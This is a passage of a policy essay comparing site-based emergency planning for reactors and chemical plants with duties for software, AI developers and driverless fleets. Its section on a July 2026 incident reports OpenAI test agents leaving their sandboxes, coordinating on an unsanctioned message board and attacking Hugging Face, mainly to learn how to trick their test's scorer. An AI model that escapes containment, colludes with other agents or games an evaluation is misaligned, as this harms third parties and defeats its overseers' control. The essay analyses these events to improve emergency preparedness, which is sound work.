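The operator also needs staff who are free to call the authorities. It must show by a detailed analysis that nobody on shift has other work that would delay an emergency task, so the plan cannot have the same person closing valves and telephoning the county. Communication systems need backup power, and the operator tests its links with nearby state and local governments every month. A separate data link sends reactor pressures, temperatures, release rates and weather readings to the NRC. Such a link might have shortened the two days the agency needed to understand the damage at Three Mile Island.

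The operator recommends protective actions along with the alert. Its staff project the doses outside the site and consider how long people would need to leave, using NRC-approved evacuation time estimates that state and local planners also receive. If evacuating one side of the zone would take six hours and the cloud would arrive in one, people may be safer indoors than in stalled traffic.

These estimates go out of date as towns grow. Under the current appendix, the operator must revise them if population growth would lengthen the slowest evacuation by 25 percent or 30 minutes, whichever is less. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would drop this duty between the ten-yearly censuses, partly because few operators had ever reached the threshold.

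### The four emergency classes

American operators sort emergencies into four classes, so a county that hears the class by telephone knows roughly how serious the emergency is and what it should start doing.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Usual response outside |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may have slipped, but staff expect no release that needs a response | Officials take the call and stand by |
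| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or may do so | Emergency centres bring in key staff |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will | Centres open fully and monitoring teams go out |
| General emergency | Serious core damage has happened or is close, and containment may fail | Officials start protective actions near the plant |

Authorities currently start protective actions inside the planning zone promptly after the operator declares a general emergency, without waiting for measurements. The NRC now argues that this precautionary approach is only one option, and that officials who have enough time could base their decision on actual conditions. This would address some of McKenna's complaint about needless evacuations, but it would also give officials one more decision to make during the accident.

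The operator must base its action levels on conditions inside the plant as well as on radiation monitoring. The appendix gives containment pressure and the response of the emergency cooling system as examples. Rising pressure can give warning while the radioactive material is still inside, before a monitor at the fence detects a release. A fixed threshold also helps a shift manager who is reluctant to alert the county at night, because anyone can check afterwards whether the reading had passed it.

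The operator discusses and agrees the initial action levels with state and local officials, the NRC approves them, and the operator reviews them with those officials every year. An operator that wants to replace its whole set of levels needs a licence amendment. This process gives the county a chance to argue, before an accident happens, about which readings should trigger a call.

Operators can also misread their instruments, as they did at Three Mile Island, and a plant that loses electricity may lose its readings altogether. Action levels should include the loss of important instruments as a reason to declare an emergency.

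Seveso III has no common set of emergency classes, so the chlorine plant's supervisor has to judge each event. The plant and the town could still agree on their own triggers. For example, one gas detector sounding could mean a call to the fire brigade, and two sounding at the fence could mean a warning to the neighbours.

### Who declares, who decides and who commands

In the American system, the operator declares the emergency because its staff see the readings first. Having a regulator or minister declare it would protect against a company that plays down its troubles, but officials would have to be called and briefed before they could act. The data link to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers some of the same protection without that delay, since the agency can check the operator's reports against data from the reactor.

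The operator can only recommend what the public should do. Its plan must identify the state or local officials who order and control protective actions. The authorities remain responsible for the sirens and may warn the whole zone at once or one part at a time. A warning depends on an official being awake and willing to order it, and the operator must show that the authorities can make that decision promptly.

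Even a prompt official may be too slow to respond to a very fast release, such as a chlorine leak that reaches the nearest houses in five minutes. French law therefore lets the external plan give the operator some urgent tasks in immediate danger, such as warning the neighbours and stopping traffic. The operator performs these tasks on the authority's behalf until officials can take over. The public authority still decides in advance what the warning says and what triggers it.

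In a reactor emergency, the operator normally keeps command of the plant while public authorities direct the response outside it, and an on-site emergency coordinator handles the exchange of information between them. The division is less clear in a chemical fire because the town's firefighters have to work inside the site. In France, the site's management directs the response under the internal plan, and the prefect takes overall direction when the external plan starts. Even then, the fire commander needs someone from the plant to say which pipes are still under pressure. A plan should name the event that changes who is in charge, because wording such as "when the situation requires it" can lead to a dispute over command during the emergency.

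### Late alerts and false alarms

A manager who expects to fix a problem in ten minutes has a motive to delay reporting it. The Code of Federal Regulations bars operators from treating the 15 minutes allowed for declaring an emergency as a grace period for restoring the plant and so avoiding the declaration. They may do urgent safety work first, but only if the delay still leaves the authorities a chance to protect the public.

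Strict limits of this kind could produce many false alarms, and people stop heeding sirens that repeatedly prove false. The four classes reduce this risk because an operator can report a small problem without implying a large one. Separating the declaration from the public warning also helps, because if the operator declares an alert and the problem passes, only a few officials have been disturbed. Regulators can encourage prompt declarations by investigating late ones and not punishing early ones made in good faith.

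The drawback is that a warning has to go through two groups of people, and either may hesitate. In both of the following accidents, the alarm had been raised long before the public heard what to do.

### Fukushima, March 2011

An earthquake struck north-east Japan at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out most of its electrical power.

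- At 3:42 p.m. the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), notified the government that the plant had lost power.
- At 4:45 p.m. it reported that it could not confirm that cooling water was reaching two reactors.
- At 7:03 p.m. the national government declared a nuclear emergency.
- At 8:50 p.m. Fukushima Prefecture, acting on its own, told people within 2 kilometres to leave.
- At 9:23 p.m. the national government ordered evacuation within 3 kilometres. It extended the area to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening.

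TEPCO made its first call quickly, but the emergency declaration, which Japanese law reserved for the prime minister, came more than two hours after the company's second report.

Japan had planned for the company, the ministries and the local governments to coordinate their response from an off-site centre in Okuma, about 5 kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut the centre's electricity, its backup generator failed, and most of its communication lines were down. Many of the officials assigned there never arrived. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and on 15 March its staff left for the prefectural office in Fukushima City. By then the prime minister's office in Tokyo was making the main decisions, and some mayors had learned of evacuation orders from television.

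Command inside the plant also became confused. On the evening of 12 March, a TEPCO representative at the prime minister's office told the plant manager to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the prime minister had not yet approved it. The manager pretended to obey and kept pumping.

Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012 and adopted emergency classes with action levels based on the condition of the plant. People within about 5 kilometres of a plant now prepare to leave before a release, and planning extends to about 30 kilometres. New off-site centres must be located between those two distances and have better protection against radiation and more than one means of communication.

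The centre at Okuma was so close to the plant that the accident disabled it, and it depended on electricity and telephone lines that the same earthquake had damaged. American operators must have an emergency operations facility 10 to 25 miles from the reactor, or a nearer one with a backup at that distance. The NRC's 2026 proposal would instead set the location in relation to the edge of the planning zone. This is logical for a small reactor with a small zone, but distance from the zone is a poor guide to whether the facility will still work after an earthquake, which damages roads and telephone lines over the same area whether the reactor is large or small.

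### Rouen, September 2019

Early on 26 September 2019, a fire broke out at the Lubrizol plant in Rouen, in northern France. The plant made lubricant additives and was an upper-tier Seveso site. The fire also burned a neighbouring warehouse, and the two sites lost about 9,500 tonnes of products. A black plume crossed the city and the farmland beyond it.

The fire began at about 2:40 a.m., and firefighters were soon at work. Officials informed the press and posted on social media before dawn, but the prefect did not have the sirens sounded until about 8 a.m. By then many people had left for work or school. Residents complained that they did not know what the sirens meant or what was in the smoke. Officials published a list of the burned Lubrizol products on 1 October, five days after the fire.

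The prefect defended his decision by saying that most people were asleep indoors, and that sirens in the night might have sent them into the street or caused panic. This argument has merit, since the advice for a toxic plume is usually to stay inside. It applies much less well to night-shift workers and early commuters, who were already outside. It also shows a limit of sirens, because people woken by one would not know from the sound alone that they should close the windows and go back to bed.

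In 2022, France introduced FR-Alert, which sends written warnings to mobile phones in a chosen area. Rules adopted in 2020 require operators to keep an up-to-date record of what they store, ready for the emergency services. The government also set up a bureau to investigate industrial accidents.

American practice is also moving towards phone alerts. The national alerting system run by FEMA can send a warning to mobile phones, radio, television and weather radio at once. The NRC argues that such a system needs no designated backup because its channels already work in parallel, and it proposes to relax the requirement for one. That reasoning holds if only one channel fails, but a power cut could silence phone masts and televisions together, in a common-cause failure. A county might then need a backup such as a loudspeaker van.

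### How joint exercises work

The Seveso directive requires the operator and the authority to test their plans at least every three years, but not to test them together. The chlorine plant could rehearse a leak in March and the town an evacuation in October, and both would meet the requirement without anyone trying the telephone call that connects the two plans.

American reactor rules require exercises to include that connection. Every two years, the operator must exercise its own plan, and each off-site authority with a role must take full part in an exercise of the off-site plan. An authority with several reactors nearby can take full part at one and a smaller part at the others. States within 50 miles must also rehearse protecting food and water at least every five years. One of these exercises was due at the Peach Bottom plant in the week of 27 April 2026, and FEMA was to evaluate both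 Pennsylvania and Maryland, according to SMNewsNet's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania and the State of Maryland* (2026).

In a full-participation exercise, the governments and the operator must deploy enough people and equipment to show that they could handle the accident in the scenario. In a partial-participation exercise, officials practise making decisions and communicating, but most field crews do not deploy. Members of the public never have to take part, so an exercise can show whether the county opens its shelters but not whether residents would follow the evacuation route.

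As with the written plans, FEMA judges the governments and the NRC judges the operator. FEMA's evaluators use a set of criteria, each covering one emergency function, such as communication between responders, estimating doses or alerting the public (FEMA, *Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Assessment Areas, Sub-elements, and Demonstration Criteria*). The agency has tried to make the scoring less mechanical. A strategic review published by FEMA (1998) recommended fewer criteria and more flexible scenarios. FEMA later announced in *Radiological Emergency Preparedness*, a notice on evaluation methods, that six broad evaluation areas would replace an older set of 34 items. Broader areas leave more room for judgement, which helps when a county solves a problem in an unexpected way but makes it harder to compare counties.

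Under the FEMA rules in eCFR, FEMA responds to a poor exercise result by briefing the participants within 48 hours and promptly reporting any deficiencies to the state in writing. The state then changes its plan or takes other corrective action, which can include a remedial exercise to repeat the parts that went badly enough to affect public safety. FEMA also discusses its evaluation at a meeting near the plant that is open to the public and the press. A state that stops holding exercises can lose FEMA's approval of its plan. Serious deficiencies that nobody corrects can eventually lead to the shutdown decision that the NRC's licensing rules provide for.

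Similarly, the operator must hold a formal critique after each exercise or drill and correct any weaknesses found. The NRC can require a remedial exercise if it cannot tell whether the operator's emergency staff have kept their key skills.

A new plant must hold a full-participation exercise before it runs at full power. The exercise must currently take place within two years before the licence is issued or fuel is due to be loaded, and if more than a year passes after the exercise, the operator must test its on-site plan again. The NRC proposes to remove the two-year limit so that a construction delay would not force everyone to repeat the exercise. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August 2026 as the closing date for comments. The change would spare volunteer fire crews some work, but it could also let a plant start up years after its exercise,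 when the people who took part have left.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

The usual complaint about exercises is that they simulate accidents the plan can handle. Everyone knows the date, the right people are on duty, and the weather is scripted. Japan held national nuclear exercises every year before 2011, but they rehearsed using off-site centres that had power and working telephones, and did not prepare officials for a severe accident during an earthquake and tsunami.

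The American appendix has several rules to prevent this. Operators must choose scenarios that do not train people to expect the next event. Over each eight-year cycle, they must include an attack on the plant, an accident that escalates quickly, and one with little or no radioactive release. The last is useful because staff who have learned that every exercise ends in a general emergency may declare one out of habit. Operators must also send the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise, giving the agency time to reject one that is too easy.

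Some scripting is hard to avoid in a large joint exercise, because if control-room staff fixed the simulated reactor fault in the first half-hour, the county would have nothing left to practise. Exercise controllers may therefore step in to keep the accident going. Between these exercises, operators hold smaller drills in which staff may solve the problem their own way and instructors may pause to teach. Staff probably learn more from the drills, but the large exercise is a better test of whether the organisations can work together.

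There is little direct evidence that exercises improve real responses. No American power reactor has had a general emergency since Three Mile Island, so nobody can compare how well-exercised and badly exercised counties respond to the accident they have practised for. Studies of emergency exercises in other fields mostly measure how confident and knowledgeable participants feel afterwards, and people can feel confident about a bad plan. The NRC's studies of unplanned evacuations do not show how much faster or safer a rehearsed evacuation would have been, either.

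Exercises are more convincing as a way of finding faults. If nobody answers the county's number, or a shift takes 25 minutes to declare an emergency, the evaluators have found a fault in the real system, because an accident would involve the same telephone and staff. They learn much less about traffic, panic or a hospital full of real patients. An inexpensive and fairly realistic test of the link between the plans would be for the plant to call the county unannounced at three on a Sunday morning, with someone timing how long it takes to reach an official with the authority to sound the sirens.

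## What changes when the hazard is software running in many places

Site-based emergency planning assumes that the site has a boundary and a single operator, that harm fades with distance, and that accidents happen in one place at a time. Software fits all four assumptions less well, to a degree that depends on who runs it and how a fault spreads. One telephone call at night can test the link between a plant and its county, but a software company might have to reach thousands of organisations in dozens of countries, and the fault could already have disabled some of their systems.

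### Control without a fence

Suppose one company (the developer) trains an AI model, a cloud provider (the host) runs it, and an ambulance service (the deployer) uses it to sort emergency calls. The developer is the nearest counterpart of the chlorine plant's operator, but the knowledge that the plant's operator holds alone is split among all three here. The developer knows how the model behaved in tests, the host knows which computers it is running on, and only the ambulance service knows what happens to callers if the model stops.

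Each of the three can also stop something different. The ambulance service can go back to sorting calls by hand, the host can switch off computers, and the developer can block a user or withdraw the model. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that the party with technical control over a shutdown mechanism may not be the technology's developer or owner. A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop a system at once. An official who issues one therefore has to establish the source of the problem, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and whom to call, all of which are known before an accident at a chlorine plant.

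Developers put a boundary of sorts around risky models by testing them in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. But a sandbox is itself software, and a capable program may find a fault in it. Unlike a fence, it also does not settle who is responsible for what lies outside. A planner could instead divide responsibility by control, so that the developer's internal plan covers whatever the developer can switch off or repair and the external plan covers the rest, but that division would change every time the developer signed up a new host.

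### Dependency and copying in place of distance

Planners can draw a circle on a map to show who is at risk from a chlorine cloud, but this is almost no use for software. A faulty program directly affects a bank that installs it on another continent, but may not affect an office next door to the developer that uses different software. Planners therefore need a list of the organisations that depend on the program and what they use it for.

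Such a list is hard to complete because dependence can be indirect. A patient may rely on a hospital, which relies on a booking service, which relies on an AI model that neither the patient nor the hospital has heard of. The list would also miss organisations that the software can reach over the internet even though they do not use it.

The Seveso Directive's thresholds work because the tonnes of a substance on a site cap how much can escape. A program can be copied any number of times without loss, so the main physical limit is the supply of computers able to run it.

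### How trouble reaches many places at once

Software can fail widely because an update is faulty, because a shared service is lost, or because the software spreads on its own. Each requires different preparations.

A supplier that sends every customer the same faulty update can stop it from spreading further by withdrawing it. Machines that have already installed the update may still need to be repaired one at a time, so the plan needs a quick way to withdraw updates and many people to make repairs.

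If many organisations rely on a service that runs in one place, such as a hosted AI model, a single failure stops all of them. Repair is simpler because it happens at the host, and users recover at about the same time, but they need a way to work in the meantime. A shutdown order has the same effect on users as an outage, so a regulator who contains one danger by stopping a model that an ambulance service uses creates another. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that cutting off power and data networks to contain an AI system could disrupt supply chains and life-support equipment. As with the evacuations that McKenna criticised, the protective action could do more harm than the accident.

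When software spreads by itself, withdrawing the original does not stop the copies. The Internet Worm of 1988 spread this way. Muffett, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, says it reached up to 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected to the internet. Responders have to find the copies faster than new ones appear, often on computers whose owners have no connection with whoever wrote the program.

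### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a routine update to the program's configuration data. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the program expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The program then read memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed. A separate program that checks updates had failed to catch the error because of a bug. Four earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble.

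CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024). That was a small fraction of all Windows machines, but Microsoft attributed the broad effects to the many CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. *Recent CrowdStrike outage* (Nadeau) lists airlines, banks, hospitals, police departments and emergency call centres among the organisations disrupted. External plans for a chemical plant depend on the police and the control room working normally when the accident starts.

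The repairs took much longer than the withdrawal. CrowdStrike and its customers at first had to fix machines by hand, and automated methods became available only on 22 July. If a technician needed 15 minutes for each machine, 8.5 million machines would take more than 2 million hours. The number of the company's Windows programs online was back to over 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July. By 29 July it was at about 99 percent, which is within the normal weekly variation. Because these figures include machines that never crashed, they understate the share of crashed machines still out of action.

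Warning customers individually would have taken far too long. Nadeau gives CrowdStrike nearly 30,000 subscribers, and telephoning them all at five minutes a call would take 2,500 hours. It was also hard for an outsider to see who was responsible, because the computers that went blank were running Windows, although Microsoft had not sent the update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) stated that this was not a Microsoft incident and described the help the company was giving anyway.

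Customers had little chance to protect themselves in advance. They could run the main program one or two versions behind the latest, which gives others time to discover faults. But this choice did not extend to the kind of update that failed, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company promised to give customers more control and to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the machines it eventually crashed, and stopped there, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But releasing updates in stages means that most customers wait longer for protection against new attacks, and these updates are sent quickly to provide that protection.

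### Why the average hides the danger

To see why shared faults overwhelm responders, suppose 1,000 organisations each run a copy of a program, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year.

| How failures arise | Expected failures per year | Chance of more than 20 in a year | What a very bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails independently | 10 | Under 0.2% | A little over 20 failures, spread over the year |
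| One shared fault stops every copy | 10 | 1% | All 1,000 fail together |
| Independent failures at 0.9% each, plus a shared fault at 0.1% | About 10 | Under 0.2% | All 1,000 fail together |

Suppose also that one repair team needs five days to restore an organisation. Ten independent failures would require 50 days of work and occur an average of about five weeks apart. One team could handle most of that and borrow help when two failures overlapped. If all 1,000 copies failed together, the repairs would require 5,000 days of work. Ten teams would need 500 days, and they could not borrow help because neighbouring teams would already be busy.

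The last row is probably closest to real software, where most failures are local and a few are shared. Its average and its chance of exceeding 20 failures are close to those of the first row. A regulator who compared programs only on those figures would treat the two as equally safe, although the program in the last row could fail everywhere in the same hour.

Past performance is also a poor guide. With independent failures, 20 years of operation would produce about 200 incidents. If the only danger is a shared fault with a 1 percent yearly chance, there is an 82 percent chance of no failures in the same period, and the more dangerous program would then have the better record. Emergency planners therefore have to look for what the copies have in common, such as a supplier, an update system or a host, rather than wait for it to show up in incident statistics.

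### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its sandbox.

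The agents instead found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated their behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

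The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the tests; on-call staff advise that they need not stop them | |
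| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, take it offline, and resume testing two days later | |
| 11–13 July | Testing continues | Agents break into production systems |
| 16 July | | The company announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads investigators to the connection | OpenAI tells the company about it |
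| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public | |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its staff closed the security holes, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone could tell them whose agents were responsible. The most striking entry in the table is the 17 July inquiry, in which the company running the agents asked the victim whether it should be worried, much as if a chemical plant had phoned the town to ask about a smell of gas.

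Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. These signals appeared before any harm outside, like rising containment pressure at a reactor. If unauthorised internet access by a test agent had been an emergency action level, OpenAI would have had to declare an emergency in May.

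A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear threshold for when loss of control should set off an emergency response. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside its operator's direction and the operator cannot readily stop it. Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident would probably not meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI did shut the agents down, so a duty to warn others that relied on that definition would not have helped Hugging Face.

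The independent investigators examined only how the agents behaved, mostly using records of 7 to 13 July that OpenAI supplied. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of what its staff knew and when comes largely from the company's own report.

### What a developer can still stop

How much a developer can do in an emergency depends on how it has released the model. The important question is who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. From easiest to hardest to stop, the main arrangements are:

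| Release | What the developer can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Any user, any version or the whole model | Damage already done elsewhere, and stolen copies |
| Hosted by a partner | Whatever its contract and technical access allow, and otherwise only what the host agrees to stop | Copies that the host is slow or unwilling to shut down |
| Downloadable weights | New downloads from its own site | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

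Shutdown can take time even in the easiest case, when only the developer runs the model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI began stopping the tests by 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running. A developer can stop only the copies it knows about, so it needs a list of them before an emergency.

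When a partner hosts the model, the developer also needs someone there who will answer at night and has the authority to act. An ambulance service that buys the model through the host may have no contract with the developer, and a warning might have to pass through two companies before reaching it.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses most of its control over the model, although cloud providers can still shut down copies in their own data centres. Somani and colleagues note that people can run and modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in the attack. OpenAI sells access to hosted models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open-source ones. The prediction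 still matters for planning, because a regime that relied on developers to stop their models would have no one to contact about open-source ones.

Besides how easily a model can be stopped, it matters whether responders can use it in an emergency. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords and other evidence in house. A public authority that expects to use AI in its response may want a copy of a model that no outside company can switch off.

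### Ways in which software is easier to handle

Stopping the source may be easier for a faulty update or a hosted model than at a chemical plant. Released chlorine cannot be put back in the tank, but CrowdStrike withdrew its update, and machines that first connected after that were safe. A developer that hosts its own model can do more, because blocking access stops new actions by that model everywhere without anyone having to leave home. Software can also leave a detailed record. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It is harder to notice the trouble in time and to restore service to everyone who depended on the software than to stop the source.

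Existing law also covers hazards that spread beyond one site. The Seveso III directive requires authorities to identify groups of sites at risk of domino accidents, and the operators of those sites must exchange information. The groups are based on geography, but a regulator could apply the same idea to a host and the essential services that depend on it. Operators of driverless fleets and digital networks already have emergency duties that are not tied to a single site.

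Disease control is a closer comparison for software that spreads by itself. Health authorities trace contacts, isolate cases and warn other countries, even though an outbreak has no site boundary and no operator to hold responsible. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report an event within 24 hours of assessing that it may be an international emergency. That is quick for most infections, but at Hugging Face the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

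## Emergency duties already imposed on driverless fleets and digital networks

In California, a company that operates driverless cars must answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. European Union law requires a bank, hospital or cloud provider to send its first warning of a serious computer incident within 24 hours. Both regimes divide emergency work between companies and public authorities, but only California makes much of the company's share a condition of its permit.

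### What a driverless permit requires

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive its cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to include a First Responder Interaction Plan in its application for commercial service.

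Under the California DMV's testing rules, the plan must include instructions for police and firefighters on how to recognise the car, check for passengers, disconnect the power, cut into the body safely and get the car off the road. The company must review the plan at least once a year and update it in response to incidents. The chemical plant's internal plan is mostly for its own staff, but a robotaxi has no staff on board, so the company writes instructions for outsiders who may reach the car first.

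The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies applying to run lighter vehicles without drivers have also had to certify that they can meet several duties under a 2024 state law.

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line whenever a car is on a public road | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official who uses the voice link in a car | 30 seconds |
| Stop a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it | None |
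| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes after an official's message |
| Give an official everything needed to start sending such messages | 30 business days after a request |

A company meets the two-minute limit by issuing the direction. Neither the DMV's rules nor the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets a deadline for the last car to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars inside the area must leave, others must stay out, and the company may lose part or all of its permit for violations. A fire department that first asks for access on the night of a fire could wait six weeks for it, as the last row of the table shows.

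The statute bars the DMV from renewing or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the telephone, voice-link and override duties. This condition does not cover the duty to clear an area, but the DMV requires applicants to certify that they meet that duty too. A permit for commercial service has no expiry date, so an established company mostly faces this check when it wants to expand.

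The city has a much smaller role. The company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when it will start and whom to contact, but it does not need their approval. The permit also does not depend on whether the city has a plan for a stalled fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, before the new time limits applied, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo had robotaxis all over the city. Their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

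The requests that did go to remote workers overwhelmed them. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

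The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The authority also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, which could include several by the same car.

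A company with enough remote workers for ordinary days can have far too few during a power cut. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of 1,000 cars sends a request once every five hours and a worker needs two minutes to deal with it. Seven workers can keep up. If a power cut makes every car send four requests an hour, the company needs more than 130. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

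A duty to answer within 30 seconds would have made the 53-minute hold a clear violation. It might also have led Waymo to keep staff for officials' calls separate from staff who help cars. But the worker who answers still has to move the car, and the rules set no time limit for that. They also set no minimum staffing for a failure of the whole fleet.

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The DMV requires a redundant communications network and a description of what the cars will do if the link fails, but the same power cut could also disable the redundant network.

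On 4 July 2026, three days after the new duties took effect, robotaxis stalled again among more than 100,000 people watching fireworks on the waterfront, even though the city had planned a restricted area in advance. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, some cars reportedly ran out of charge, and tow trucks stuck in the same traffic took three to four hours to remove some of them. An order to leave an area is of little use when cars have no charge and tow trucks cannot reach them quickly.

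San Francisco kept robotaxis out of much of its northern waterfront for eight hours a day during Fleet Week in October (CBS News, *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*). This avoids having to move cars through a crowd, but it suits only emergencies whose dates officials know in advance.

The DMV now requires companies to report "immobilizations" every quarter and to state whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. This is a useful way to look for common-cause failures. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Most of the 1,593 stops in December would probably not have counted, although a car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes and then drives off does much the same harm as one that has to be retrieved.

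California has since passed another law, Senate Bill 1246, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will need technicians who can go to the scene, and will have to notify local governments during systemwide failures, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that the notice must give the cars' location and status, and that companies will face local penalties for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes. Of these duties, the notice most resembles a reactor operator's alert, because the company must send it without waiting for a dispatcher to call.

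### Stopping a fleet through its permit

In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews. The DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permits, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise was accused of pausing the video before the dragging when it showed the crash to officials. The company never regained permission to run cars without a human driver.

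The suspension halted every driverless Cruise car in the state, which was sensible because they shared the software that had made the mistake. It came 22 days after the crash, which was slow for an emergency measure. It caused the public little inconvenience because people could take a bus or another taxi.

The DMV now has intermediate powers to reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or to require a person in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can use them immediately, and a request for a hearing does not delay the order.

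In August 2026 the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo expand to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. The two fleet-wide disruptions in San Francisco had not prevented the approval. On 11 November, however, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three of its cars had entered the same closed construction area on a freeway the week before. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

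California thus requires the company to submit a plan and commit to response times before it can operate, and the state can withdraw part of the permission if the company performs badly. It does not require the company to show beforehand that it can cope with the whole fleet stopping at once. The DMV could run a simple test in which the company simulates a request from every car in the city while an official calls the emergency line.

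### Company and national plans under NIS2

The European Union's Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, banking and digital services. It classifies them as "essential" or "important" entities, depending mainly on their sector and size.

Article 21 covers much of what an internal plan would. Each entity must take measures in proportion to its risks, including incident handling, backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. It must also address the security of its supply chain, which matters when its services depend on someone else's software.

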